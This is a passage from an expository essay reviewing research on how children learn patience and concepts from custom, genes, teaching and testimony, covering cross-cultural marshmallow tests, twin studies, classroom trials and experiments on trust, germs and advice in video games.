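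A child can stop relying on an adult's promises and still learn facts from her, which matters for the larger question about borrowed concepts. In Pesch and Koenig's experiment, children whom the adult had let down later shared fewer paper coins with her than the other children did. But they were just as willing to ask her where an object was hidden and to believe her answer.

### Meals in Japan and presents in the United States

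Children in Japan usually wait until everyone has food and then say *itadakimasu* ("I humbly receive") together before eating. They follow this custom at home, in restaurants and at school. American children get less practice at waiting for food but more at waiting for presents, which may sit under a Christmas tree for days or stay wrapped until the end of a birthday party. Japanese children receive presents throughout the year and usually open them immediately.

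Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, used these customs to test whether waiting can be a habit. They gave 80 children in Japan and 58 in Colorado, aged four and five, the usual choice between one reward now and two later. They randomly assigned each child either a marshmallow or a small wrapped toy as the reward.

| Median wait | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
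| Japan | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

Japanese children waited about three times as long for food as for gifts, and American children waited about four times as long for gifts as for food. The American difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), but the reversal between the countries was clear (p = 0.002), and the researchers had predicted it before collecting the data.

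Parents also reported how often their children waited for others before eating. Japanese children who waited for others more frequently also waited longer for the marshmallow (a correlation of 0.57), but not reliably longer for the gift. The evidence about habit is weaker for the American children, because nobody measured how much practice they had at waiting to open presents. The American children also liked opening gifts more than eating marshmallows, which could have made two gifts more worth waiting for or, equally, made the first one harder to resist.

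The custom comes from other people, but a child also practises it several times a day. Parents and teachers decide when she has to wait, and the food she gets after each wait rewards her for waiting. Social learning and reward learning are both involved, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes. It does show that a child can learn to wait for one thing without becoming patient about another.

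### Korea, China and Cameroon

*Bilingual and Bicultural* (Ernst, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how long 189 children, aged about four to eight, waited for treats. Each child could ring a bell to get two treats immediately, or wait for the experimenter to return and get ten. The median wait was 15 minutes for English-speaking American children, 13.3 for Korean-English bilingual children in the United States and 11.3 for children in South Korea. After the researchers adjusted for age and vocabulary, both American groups were more likely than the children in Korea to wait the full 15 minutes. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the Korean tradition of waiting for the eldest person in the family to take the first bite.

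Ernst and colleagues suggest that the test didn't trigger the Korean custom because it offered a choice and no older person was eating. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Japanese children also faced a choice and sat alone, yet they waited. Waiting for an elder may be a narrower habit than waiting until everyone has food, but the theory is hard to test if the custom can be redefined whenever a prediction fails.

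The Korean study by Ernst and colleagues also didn't compare food with gifts, so differences in family income or schooling could have produced the gap between the countries. The Japanese comparison is more convincing because such differences would not easily make one country's children more patient with food and the other's more patient with gifts. Repeating the Korean study with both rewards and a measure of each child's habits would help.

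The American children's long waits for food are consistent with the short waits in Colorado. Ernst and colleagues tested older children, let them choose a favourite treat, and offered two at once or ten for waiting. By the earlier formula, waiting is now the better choice if d × (1 + 4p) is greater than 1, assuming ten treats are worth five times as much as two. A child with a d of 0.6 and a p of 0.5 should eat the single marshmallow at once but wait for the ten treats.

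Results from other countries are mixed too. Ding, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Waiting for the better reward*, compared 75 Chinese and 61 British children aged three to five. A turning tray brought a less attractive sticker within reach after 5 seconds and a better one after 15. The Chinese children did better overall in the experiment that varied whether they could see the rewards. This fits the emphasis on self-restraint in Chinese upbringing. But the children had to wait only ten seconds longer for the better sticker, so the result is weak evidence about a wait of 15 minutes.

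*Adaptive habits* (Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Cameroonian children waited longer for a larger reward than German children did. Children also tended to wait longer if their parents thought it important to respect elders. Yucatec Maya children in Mexico left the room during such tests because they did not want to sit doing nothing. A researcher who recorded only the waiting time would have mistaken this for impatience.

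### Habit, trust and self-control

A child may leave a marshmallow alone because she always waits before eating, because she believes the adult will bring another, or because she is good at resisting temptation in general. Most marshmallow tests can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison of food and gifts best separates habit from general self-control. Because the researchers assigned the rewards at random, the Japanese children offered marshmallows should have had about as much self-control as those offered gifts, yet they waited three times as long. Trust doesn't easily explain the difference either. The adult made the same promise in both cases, so the children would have had to believe that she would return with food but not with a present.

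The experiments with reliable and unreliable adults isolate trust in a similar way. Random assignment should have made the children's habits and self-control about equal on average, so the adult's behaviour must have caused the difference. The experiment with green and orange groups points to another influence, which none of the three explanations covers. The children had not practised waiting with their group, and both versions of the story gave them the same evidence about the adult, so they seem to have waited partly because other children in their group did.

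General self-control still plays a part. Yanaoka and colleagues found that children whose parents rated them better at controlling their impulses waited longer. In Japan, these ratings predicted how long children waited for gifts but not for food, as we would expect if habit reduces the need for self-control. However, the test of this pattern across both countries and both rewards was not significant, so a larger study would have to confirm it.

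The evidence that the marshmallow test predicts how people's lives turn out is mixed for adolescents and weaker for adults. If the test mainly measured a lasting capacity for self-control, it should predict these outcomes. Watts (2018) found that its links with behaviour at age 15 were weak and rarely significant. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* (2020) used an approach closer to that of the original studies and found significant links with three of five adolescent outcomes. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* (2020) followed up 113 of the Stanford children when they were in their late forties. Their performance on the test had an average correlation of 0.02 with 11 outcomes, such as wealth, income and education. Adding self-control questionnaires from ages 17, 27 and 37 raised the average correlation to 0.19, but the combined index predicted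 just as well without the preschool test.

Among about 700 other Americans, those who had waited longer at age four had slightly more education and a lower body mass index at 26. Most of this association disappeared once researchers controlled for family background and early abilities, so one wait at age four predicts very little about a person's adult life. Self-control may still matter, and children may inherit some of their patience or learn it at school, but the test doesn't measure self-control well because too many other things affect how long a child waits.

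### Animals that save tools for later

Waiting for something better does not require human culture. Capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows can also let one reward pass to get a better one. Ding and colleagues borrowed their turning tray from research on the monkeys, and other researchers have used it with the crows. But letting food go by for ten seconds requires little planning. Saving a tool for later, as animals do in other experiments, is closer to the planning that people do.

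Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get food out of a device with a tool. They then blocked the device and left the apes in the room with two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. A few minutes later the apes had to go to another room, and keepers cleared away any tools left behind. The apes could return an hour later, but they could use the device only if they had taken a suitable tool with them and brought it back. They did this more often than their behaviour in a control condition would predict. One bonobo and one orangutan also did so after a 14-hour overnight wait.

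Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tried something similar with five ravens, a species not known to use tools in the wild. The ravens learned to open a box with a particular stone and to exchange a token with a person for food. Later, when neither the box nor the person was present, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone or token among useless objects. The box or the person came back 15 minutes later. The ravens succeeded in 86 per cent of trials with the stone and 78 per cent with the token. They could also plan 17 hours ahead, and often passed up a small piece of food to take the useful object.

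Critics doubt that the ravens were thinking about the future. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) pointed out that the stone had already brought the birds food many times, so they might have picked it up simply because they had come to value it. In the terms used for people, the stone would be an acquired incentive, something once neutral that the animal now wants for its own sake. Lind (2018) showed with computer simulations that a learner with no picture of the future could reproduce much of the ape and raven data in this way, so success rates alone can't settle the dispute.

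Mulcahy and Call had anticipated part of this objection. In another experiment, they removed the device and rewarded apes just for returning with the tool, and these apes did worse. If the apes had learned only that carrying a tool brings food, they should have done about as well without the device. But this experiment used different apes, and very few of them.

Boeckle and colleagues (2020) addressed the criticism more directly in a later experiment with New Caledonian crows. The crows saw a baited device, chose from five objects 5 minutes later and got access to the device 10 minutes after that. The objects included tools that had worked on other devices and a low-value piece of food. The crows chose the tool that suited the device they had just seen. A general preference for tools that had brought food can't explain this, but the birds may have linked each device with its tool without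 imagining themselves using the tool.

Western scrub-jays provide evidence of planning that doesn't involve tools. Raby and colleagues (2007) let jays spend alternate mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and one where they did not. When the birds unexpectedly received nuts to store one evening, they hid about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. They had never had the chance to store food there before, so they could not have been repeating a rewarded action. But jays store food by nature, and their ability to plan for it may not extend to other kinds of planning.

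If even some of these animals plan, the ability to plan evolved without anything like human culture, and people probably do not get all of their ability from teaching. This would not explain where people get the concepts in their plans. The apes and ravens had handled the tools and devices themselves, and the experimenters used food to teach the ravens what a token was worth. None of the animals had to save a tool for a device it knew only from others, whereas a 25-year-old who signs a pension form is saving for a stage of life she knows only from other people.

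## Patience in twins, families and classrooms

A child who waits for a second marshmallow may have learned patience from her parents or inherited it from them. Two papers from the same large study of American children show why the two are hard to separate. *Household Adversity, Day to Day Experiences, and Birth/Pregnancy Complications* (2026) links hardship at home with steeper time discounting (less weight on later rewards). *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* links children's discounting with their DNA. Both findings can be right, and genes could explain part of the link with hardship, since parents who find it hard to wait may run into debt and also pass on their genes. Studies that aim to show that children learn patience from the people around them have to account for this genetic overlap.

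### How twins separate genes from the home

Researchers usually approach the problem by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins share nearly all their DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, like any brother and sister. Both kinds normally grow up together. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* explains how the method divides the differences between people into three parts:

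- heritability (A), the part that goes with genetic differences
- shared environment (C), the part due to whatever makes twins in one home alike, such as parenting
- non-shared environment (E), the part due to whatever makes them differ, including separate friendships, chance events in development and errors of measurement

If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

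r_MZ = A + C

r_DZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, so

A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ

and E is what remains, 1 − r_MZ.

*Added Value Measures in Education Show Genetic as Well as Environmental Influence* reports correlations for the school achievement of 12-year-old twins. When teachers rated achievement, the correlation was 0.80 for identical pairs and 0.55 for fraternal pairs. Heritability is then 2 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.50, shared environment is 2 × 0.55 − 0.80 = 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 is non-shared environment. With test scores, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.47, so heritability is 0.56 and shared environment is only 0.19. One possible reason ratings give a higher estimate for shared environment is that a generous teacher who rates both twins makes them look more alike, and the calculation counts this as an effect of shared environment.

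The formulas also assume that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that matter for the trait. If identical twins spend more time together and copy each other's saving habits, the resulting similarity is wrongly attributed to their genes. The formulas can also underestimate heritability, because when people marry partners who resemble them, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. If they shared 60 per cent of it in the example above, heritability would be 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63, and the shared environment would fall to about 0.18.

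Small samples are a further problem, because doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal twin correlations to estimate heritability also doubles the error. *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* (2024) based its heritability analysis on 55 identical and 41 fraternal pairs. If the true correlations were 0.5 and 0.25, the standard error of a heritability estimate from that many pairs would be about 36 percentage points, so the study could hardly distinguish a fully heritable trait from one that is not heritable at all.

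### What twin studies find about patience and values

*Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* cites twin studies in which genes accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in time discounting at age 12 and 51 per cent at age 14. Estimates for late adolescence range from 35 to 66 per cent. Part of the rise may come from measurement. If 12-year-olds answer more carelessly than 14-year-olds, more of their variation will be attributed to non-shared environment and their heritability will be lower, even if their genes matter just as much.

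Studies that look directly at DNA give much lower figures than twin studies. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* describes an analysis of 23,217 people in which the measured variants accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (2025) has since linked 11 regions of the genome with discounting. Geneticists call the gap between 12 per cent and the twin figures "missing heritability". It probably arises both because DNA studies miss rare variants and because twin studies overestimate heritability. Even 12 per cent is enough to make a simple comparison of parents and children unreliable.

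Values show a similar pattern. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, found an average heritability of 34 per cent across the traits and outcomes it measured, with 50 per cent for general risk-taking and 53 per cent for environmental concerns. Genes may influence some values through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) combined the genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, into a score for each person. Values can be arranged in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, and the score's association with them rose and fell in a regular pattern around that circle.

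C, the part that bears most directly on learning at home, is usually small in adults. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, notes that the shared environment has almost no effect on adult cognitive ability, though attitudes may be an exception. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) examined two such attitudes by comparing whole families, including parents, siblings and spouses, which provides more information than twins alone. Parents appeared to influence their children's authoritarianism (deference to authority and convention) through the environment as well as through genes. Their environmental influence on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, was negligible.

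### Miller's objection to theories of learned values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses twin studies to argue against shard theory, which holds that values are the product of past rewards. He calls it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory because it gives people only a few simple inborn drives and leaves the rest to learning. He cites a review of 17,804 traits, based on over 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 49 per cent and the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. He writes that political values are about 40 per cent heritable and that twin studies also find genetic influence on religious belief, consumer preferences and time discounting.

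Miller also argues that heritability often rises as people grow up. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. If genes set up a few drives before birth and experience did everything after that, heritability should fall with age, because people's experiences pile up.

The objection weakens the theory that children learn patience from their parents as much as the theory that they learn it from rewards. It also weakens the link between Japanese children's habits at meals and their patience with marshmallows, since a child born patient might show both. But inherited patience less easily explains why the same children were less patient with gifts.

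Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument from age in a comment on Miller's essay. He suggested that people may inherit differences in what they find rewarding and need years to find the surroundings that suit them. A girl inclined towards authoritarian ideas can't adopt them as a child if nobody around her has voiced them. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has probably come across the ideas and taken to them. Her genes then predict her opinions better than they did in childhood, but she still got the opinions from other people.

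This would also explain how time discounting could become more heritable in adolescence, when children begin to choose their own friends and handle their own money. But the explanation does not fit every trait. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* predicted that the same process would make genetic differences in authoritarianism grow with age. Young adults varied more than adolescents, but the increase came from environments that twins shared with each other and not with their other siblings.

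Shard theory's developers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, replied that they also guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Their claim was about how genes can have this influence, given that a genome cannot refer directly to an idea that a person has yet to learn. Miller answered that brains evolved in environments that reliably supply some of what they need. Every child encounters falling objects, for example, so the genome need not encode all of physics. This is a good point about gravity, and perhaps about jealousy, but it does not extend to pensions. Miller himself contrasts such regularities, which last across generations, with novelties and cultural traditions.

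### Why a shared custom disappears from the estimate

Miller describes the shared environment as everything that children in the same household and culture experience together, which is right for the household but not for customs that everyone in the study shares. A twin study normally takes all its twins from one country. A custom that every family there follows affects every twin equally, so it creates no differences between them and adds nothing to A, C or E. If every Japanese family taught children to wait until everyone has food, none of the variation in a study of Japanese twins would come from the custom, however much it affected how long they waited.

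Pooling countries brings the effect back. Imagine several countries in which patience is 50 per cent heritable, with no effect of the shared environment. The correlations within each country are 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Now suppose that the countries' averages differ, and that the variation between countries is a quarter as large as the variation within them. A researcher who put all the twins into one sample would find

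r_MZ = (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6

r_DZ = (0.25 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.4

Heritability would now be 40 per cent and shared environment 20 per cent, although nothing about any family had changed. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, did a larger version of this exercise for happiness and life satisfaction, with simulated twins and real national averages. They argue that earlier studies found almost no effect of the shared environment because they left out differences between nations. The formula can't show what causes those differences, because it would assign a gap between two countries to the shared environment even if the gap were partly genetic.

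A small C also leaves room for social learning outside the home. If one twin has a friend who saves and the other has a friend who gambles, the effect counts as non-shared environment. So does the effect of a teacher who has only one of them in class. If a school influences both twins in the same way, that effect counts as shared environment, so not all schooling belongs under E. Some social learning even counts toward heritability. Identical twins may choose more similar friends than fraternal twins because their temperaments are more alike, and then become still more alike through what they learn from those friends.

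Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, not where their ideas came from. *The winding roads to adulthood* puts the heritability of media use at 51 per cent. People learn from others what televisions and telephones are and how to use them, but once everyone has them, inherited differences in restlessness or sociability can influence how much each person uses them. Similarly, genes could explain half the variation in how much people save even if everyone had learned about saving for retirement from someone else. Miller's evidence is a strong argument against crediting parents with their children's level of patience, but it provides almost no information about where people get the concept of a pension.

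### Rich harvests and a lasting fright

In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, Galor and Özak (2016) argue that differences in patience between countries are partly due to the crops people's ancestors could grow. A farmer who plants grain instead of eating it gives up food now for a harvest later. Where planting produced larger harvests, patience brought larger rewards, and Galor and Özak think it spread through the culture there over the centuries. One way to look for this cultural influence is to study people who move.

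Farming regions differ in many ways besides potential yield, so Galor and Özak used the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. The new crops raised potential yields more in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to how patient the inhabitants already were. Galor and Özak found that people whose ancestors lived with higher potential yields are more oriented towards the long term today. The pattern also held among children of migrants born in the same country, who face the same banks, schools and pension laws but whose parents came from different places.

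The migrants' children are good evidence that the difference isn't simply a response to the institutions around them. But their parents gave them both genes and an upbringing, so the comparison can't separate the two influences. Galor and Özak allow for both, attributing the result to "selection, adaptation, and learning processes". About twenty generations have passed since the new crops arrived. For an inherited type to go from 10 to 90 per cent of a population in that time, its carriers would need to leave about 25 per cent more descendants than everyone else in every generation. People can copy a neighbour's habits much faster than that, which favours culture as an explanation for any large change since 1492, though smaller genetic changes remain possible. Children adopted from abroad would make a better test, since they get their genes from one country and their upbringing from another.

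Caution is also needed because people who emigrate may differ from those who stay. Neighbouring countries share a climate and a history, so a long list of countries contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The agricultural origins of time preference* (2014), called an early version of the paper "highly speculative of course". That is a fair description of the link between old crops and modern attitudes, because it spans several centuries in which nobody measured patience.

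Direct experience can also change patience, and much faster. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses an Italian household survey that asked about patience before and after the earthquake of 2009. People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake put less weight on later rewards than people interviewed earlier that year. They were still less patient in 2011 and 2013, and apparently in 2020 too, though by then few of them remained in the survey. Because people's genes don't determine whether an earthquake hits them, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between hardship and impatience. But the survivors already knew what saving was, so the study doesn't show how people acquire that concept.

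### Eight weeks with a time machine

A randomised trial deals with the genetic problem because random assignment evens out genes along with everything else. *Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (Alan and Ertac, 2017) reports a trial in 37 state primary schools in Istanbul, with 73 classes of eight- to ten-year-olds. Fifteen schools taught the programme in spring 2013 and ten more taught it that autumn. Pupils in the other twelve never received it.

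The children's own teachers gave the lessons, for at least two hours a week over eight weeks. In the first story, a girl called Zeynep wants to save for a bicycle but keeps seeing smaller things to buy. A time machine takes her to one future in which she has saved and another in which she has not. The class discussed how she would feel in each, then built their own time machine and pretended to visit dates such as the day of their school reports. The teachers had instructions not to tell children that waiting is always right. In another story, twin sisters differ in patience, and in one possible ending a sister doesn't wait and has no regrets.

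The researchers then offered the children real toys and stationery. In the first test, they asked how many gifts a child would want next week instead of two now. In later tests, each child divided five tokens between an earlier and a later date, and the tokens saved for later grew by a quarter or a half.

| Time since the lessons | What the researchers measured | Untaught children | Difference for taught children |
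|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | Gifts demanded for waiting a week | 3.02 | −0.83 |
| Up to 8 months | Tokens taken today, not in a week | 2.02 | −0.46 |
| 6 to 12 months, choosing anonymously | Tokens taken today, not in a week | 2.23 | −0.64 to −0.72 |
| 27 to 34 months | Tokens taken today, not in two weeks | 2.06 | −0.26 |

The first two differences are each about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the children's choices varied), and the last is 0.16. By the final test the children were in middle school, and the researchers could find only 63 per cent of them. The losses were about the same in the taught and untaught groups, so they are less likely to have produced the result.

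Teachers were out of the room during the tests, and the effect persisted when choices were anonymous and when the children had new teachers and classmates. This makes it less likely that the children had simply learned which answer adults wanted. In the final round, the taught children rated their own self-control and behaviour no better than the other children rated theirs. Alan and Ertac see this as more evidence against a wish to please, which should show up most easily in a questionnaire. It also means that they found no sign in middle school of a benefit outside the gift task.

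In primary school, children taught the programme were about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to receive a low grade for behaviour. About 23 per cent of the others received one. However, the teachers who gave these grades had also taught the programme and may have come to see their pupils more favourably. Grades in core subjects did not improve significantly.

J-PAL's *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-making and Behavior in Turkey* states that the effect lasted only for girls, for academically successful children and for those whose choices had been consistent over time. The claim about girls is too strong. The long-term effect was statistically significant for girls and not for boys, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). There is better evidence that the effect lasted longer among academically successful children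 (p = 0.03).

The trial shows that explicit instruction can make children more patient, but not which part of their planning changed. They may have learned to picture later rewards more vividly, or come to value being a patient person, which would be a new goal. Alan and Ertac consider both possibilities and say their design cannot separate them. A later experiment by Alan, Ertac and Gumus (2020), in *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?*, suggests that planning itself changed. Children who had taken a similar course planned to eat less chocolate on the earlier of two dates, and then ate even less than they had planned.

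### Other classrooms and older pupils

Results elsewhere are weaker. *The Right Timing Matters* (Breitkopf, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested a general course on emotions, relationships and responsible decisions with about 3,200 children in 135 schools in Bangladesh. The course took half an hour a week for 28 weeks. Its estimated effect on patience was 0.03 standard deviations overall, which could easily be chance. The effect was 0.14 among the youngest children, aged seven to eight, and close to zero in the three higher grades.

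Breitkopf and colleagues conclude that seven to eight is a sensitive age for learning patience. The Turkish pupils were older than that and changed more, so age can't be the only factor. The two courses took a similar number of hours, but the Turkish one spent all of them on the future. The Bangladeshi course had a larger effect on patience when the child's father was more patient than average. Such fathers may have reinforced the lessons by example, or their children may have inherited a temperament that made the lessons easier to take in. Genetic influence therefore remains a possible explanation when researchers compare families within a randomised trial.

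*Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2023) combined eleven trials of educational programmes and found an average effect on patience of 0.05 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero. The effect was about 0.18 for primary school children and declined with age, and it seemed to fade after about 20 months. The Turkish results are therefore unusually lasting, and a programme elsewhere would probably achieve less.

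Kaiser and colleagues also ran their own trial with shop owners aged 16 to 82 in rural Uganda. Half of the 108 villages received a one-day course on budgeting, saving, borrowing and investment. Fifteen months later, the younger participants made more patient choices and saved more, while the older ones were no more patient than their peers in villages without the course. Across the eleven trials, too, the evidence for any effect on patience disappears among people in their twenties. A 25-year-old who attends a seminar on pensions may therefore learn what a fund is and how it grows, but she probably won't become much more patient.

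## Advice and experience in ten video games

A 25-year-old at a pension seminar has to decide whether to believe the speaker, because she won't find out for forty years whether the fund pays what he says it will. Children also have to take somebody's word for much of what they hear, such as who their biological parents are. Paul Harris, a psychologist who studies how children learn from testimony, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004) that they learn a great deal about what exists in the world just by listening, and that they are also quite good at sensing how much people agree about it.

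### Whom children believe

Psychologists usually study children's trust by having two people name familiar objects in front of a child, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two people then give different names to an object the child has never seen. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, preschoolers tend to accept the name given by the person who was right before.

A speaker's confidence also affects whether children believe them, but past mistakes matter more. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with a confident speaker over a less confident one in 59 per cent of trials, where chance would be 50. When the confident speaker had earlier made false claims about familiar animals, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* cautions that young children may be judging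 the speaker more than the quality of the information. A child could therefore reject a true claim because the speaker had been wrong before.

Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, tested whom children trust when both the speakers and the subject are new to them. They showed 225 children in and around Paris, aged about 4 to 11, two animal puppets talking about made-up things. One puppet said "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true, and the other said "a dibleur is a bird", which might be false. Even four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the more informative puppet. They switched to the other only when the informative one said things that were obviously wrong. In a second study, with 159 children, they also assumed that speakers who said more knew more.

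Somebody who makes only safe statements can't teach anyone much, so it is reasonable to trust people who make more specific claims. But a more specific claim can be false in more ways, as Bernard and colleagues point out. If dibleurs turn out to have black beaks, "a dibleur is a bird with a yellow beak" is false, though "a dibleur is a bird" is still true. Adults may also mistake specificity for knowledge. An adviser who promises 8 per cent a year can sound better informed than one who says that returns vary.

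### How children come to believe in germs

Lane and Harris (2014) describe the puzzle that children often reject what people tell them when it clashes with what they can see, yet believe in germs, which they can't see. By age three and a half, children often explain an illness as the result of contact with germs. In *Parent–child interaction during a home STEM activity and children’s handwashing behaviors*, 75 per cent of children gave biological reasons for washing their hands, such as that soap kills germs. Their understanding is incomplete at first, and *Using Storybooks to Teach Children About Illness Transmission* notes that preschoolers also treat scraped knees and toothache as contagious.

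Children may be able to work out the idea of an invisible cause without help. Lane and Shafto (2017) tested this in *Young Children’s Attributions of Causal Power to Novel Invisible Entities* with an invented substance called plab. An adult told 48 children aged two to five that plab was invisible and turned a certain box green. The adult then dipped a spoon into an empty container and tipped the spoon over the box. Sometimes a second adult secretly pressed a switch to light the box. Children across the age range said there was something in the container only when the box lit up. In a second study, nobody mentioned an invisible substance to another 48 children, but those aged three and over still inferred that one was there when the box lit up. Many of those aged three and a half to four and a half could also use it to light the box themselves.

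So a three-year-old can think of an unseen cause that nobody has described to her. But the box lit up at once, and she could see the adult making pouring motions. A child who touches a dirty door handle falls ill days later, if at all. Adults lived with infectious diseases for thousands of years before scientists established germ theory in the nineteenth century. Children seem ready to accept the idea of germs, but they would be unlikely to get it from their own experience of illness.

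Experience could still be what convinces them once they have heard the idea. In a theory outlined by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, people believe in scientific entities mainly because they experience their effects, and in religious ones mainly because of testimony. Ma, Payir and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony*, argue that testimony is the main source of both. They point out that much of what looks like direct experience depends on what others have said. A girl who catches a cold after sharing a cup recognizes her cold as the effect of a germ only if somebody has told her that germs cause colds. This seems right about where the concept comes from, though experience could still add to her confidence.

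People's own accounts fit this only loosely. *Social learning of scientific and religious views* (Fong, Meighan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 297 adults in Australia and Malaysia. Just over half in each country said that their parents had influenced their scientific beliefs. Those who denied this were not necessarily claiming to have learned from experience. One credited school, where pupils also learn about germs mostly from testimony.

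### When a lesson ends the search

Teaching can also discourage a child from finding things out for herself. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled, and the toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. For some children, an adult said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak. For others, she did the same but then broke off to attend to something else, or seemed to make it squeak by accident, or showed them nothing. Each child then played with the toy alone.

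| What the adult did | Average play time | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 seconds | 53% | 1.30 |
| Seemed to find the squeak by accident | 133 seconds | 38% | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 seconds | – | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson had a good reason to explore less. A helpful teacher who knew about the light and the mirror would probably have shown them, so her silence is evidence that the toy does nothing else. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or several. A teacher always stops after one function if there is only one, but perhaps only 10 per cent of the time if there are more. After the lesson, the probability that the toy has only one function is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. An accidental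 squeak is equally likely either way, so it leaves the probability at 0.5.

In a second experiment, with 64 children, some overheard the lesson. Children who had the lesson themselves found 0.50 other functions on average. Those who overheard an adult teaching another child found not many more, 0.75, but those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues think children assume that another child knows about as much as they do, so a lesson meant for that child should be complete for them too. Children learned the squeak equally well in both overheard lessons, which suggests that they weren't just paying less attention when the lesson was for a parent.

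The narrowing seems to depend on how the adult teaches. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers another toy with four functions. Children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action after an adult demonstrated one function and said that this was how to play with the toy. Children who found the function themselves before the adult said this tried 5.8, and two groups who were not told this tried about 6.1. The researchers conclude that teaching and exploring can work together. However, they replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function alone, which may have left more adventurous children in the groups that had to explore.

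*A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* also reports that children copy needless steps more faithfully when an adult says "this is how we do it" than when she says "this is how she always does it". Hewlett and Roulette suggest in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* that hunter-gatherers may teach little after early childhood partly because teaching can narrow what children explore. People who frequently move need to adapt quickly, and a child who has stopped exploring may miss something useful.

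### Playing with and without advice

The toy could not harm a child, so the experiments could show the drawbacks of teaching but not how much trouble it prevents. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used video games in which players can lose lives through ignorance. The player moves a dark blue square around a grid of other coloured squares without knowing what the colours mean. Some squares kill the player, some can kill each other, and some turn into something else on contact. Each player had 15 lives to complete four levels.

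The analysis covered 120 adults, 40 in each of three groups, who each played five games chosen at random from a set of ten. The first group learned from experience alone. The second also read a message about each game from someone in the first group, and the third read messages from a computer model that had learned the games. After each game, players wrote advice for others. They could earn up to 20 cents for their own performance and up to 20 more if the person who read their advice did well.

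With advice from another person, the median number of attempts players needed fell from 4 to 2.25. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so this is good evidence that the advice caused the improvement. The same advice cut the computer model's median from 2.5 to 1.25.

Much of the benefit of advice came from avoiding mistakes. In four of the games, people and models that were warned about dangers died between 37 and 67 per cent less often. Advice also sped up discoveries. In the game *relational*, players have to push certain objects together to make new ones. Without advice, a quarter of people tested the combinations systematically and did about as well as the model, while 40 per cent failed to solve even two levels. Players who were told how to make the new objects found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster. Learning from other people's experiments can therefore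 help people who don't experiment systematically themselves.

Advice helped least in games such as *aliens* and *missileCommand*, which depend on quick reactions. A player can learn from a message that the pink squares shoot, but still has to practise dodging, just as a boy who has been told how to hunt still has to practise with a bow.

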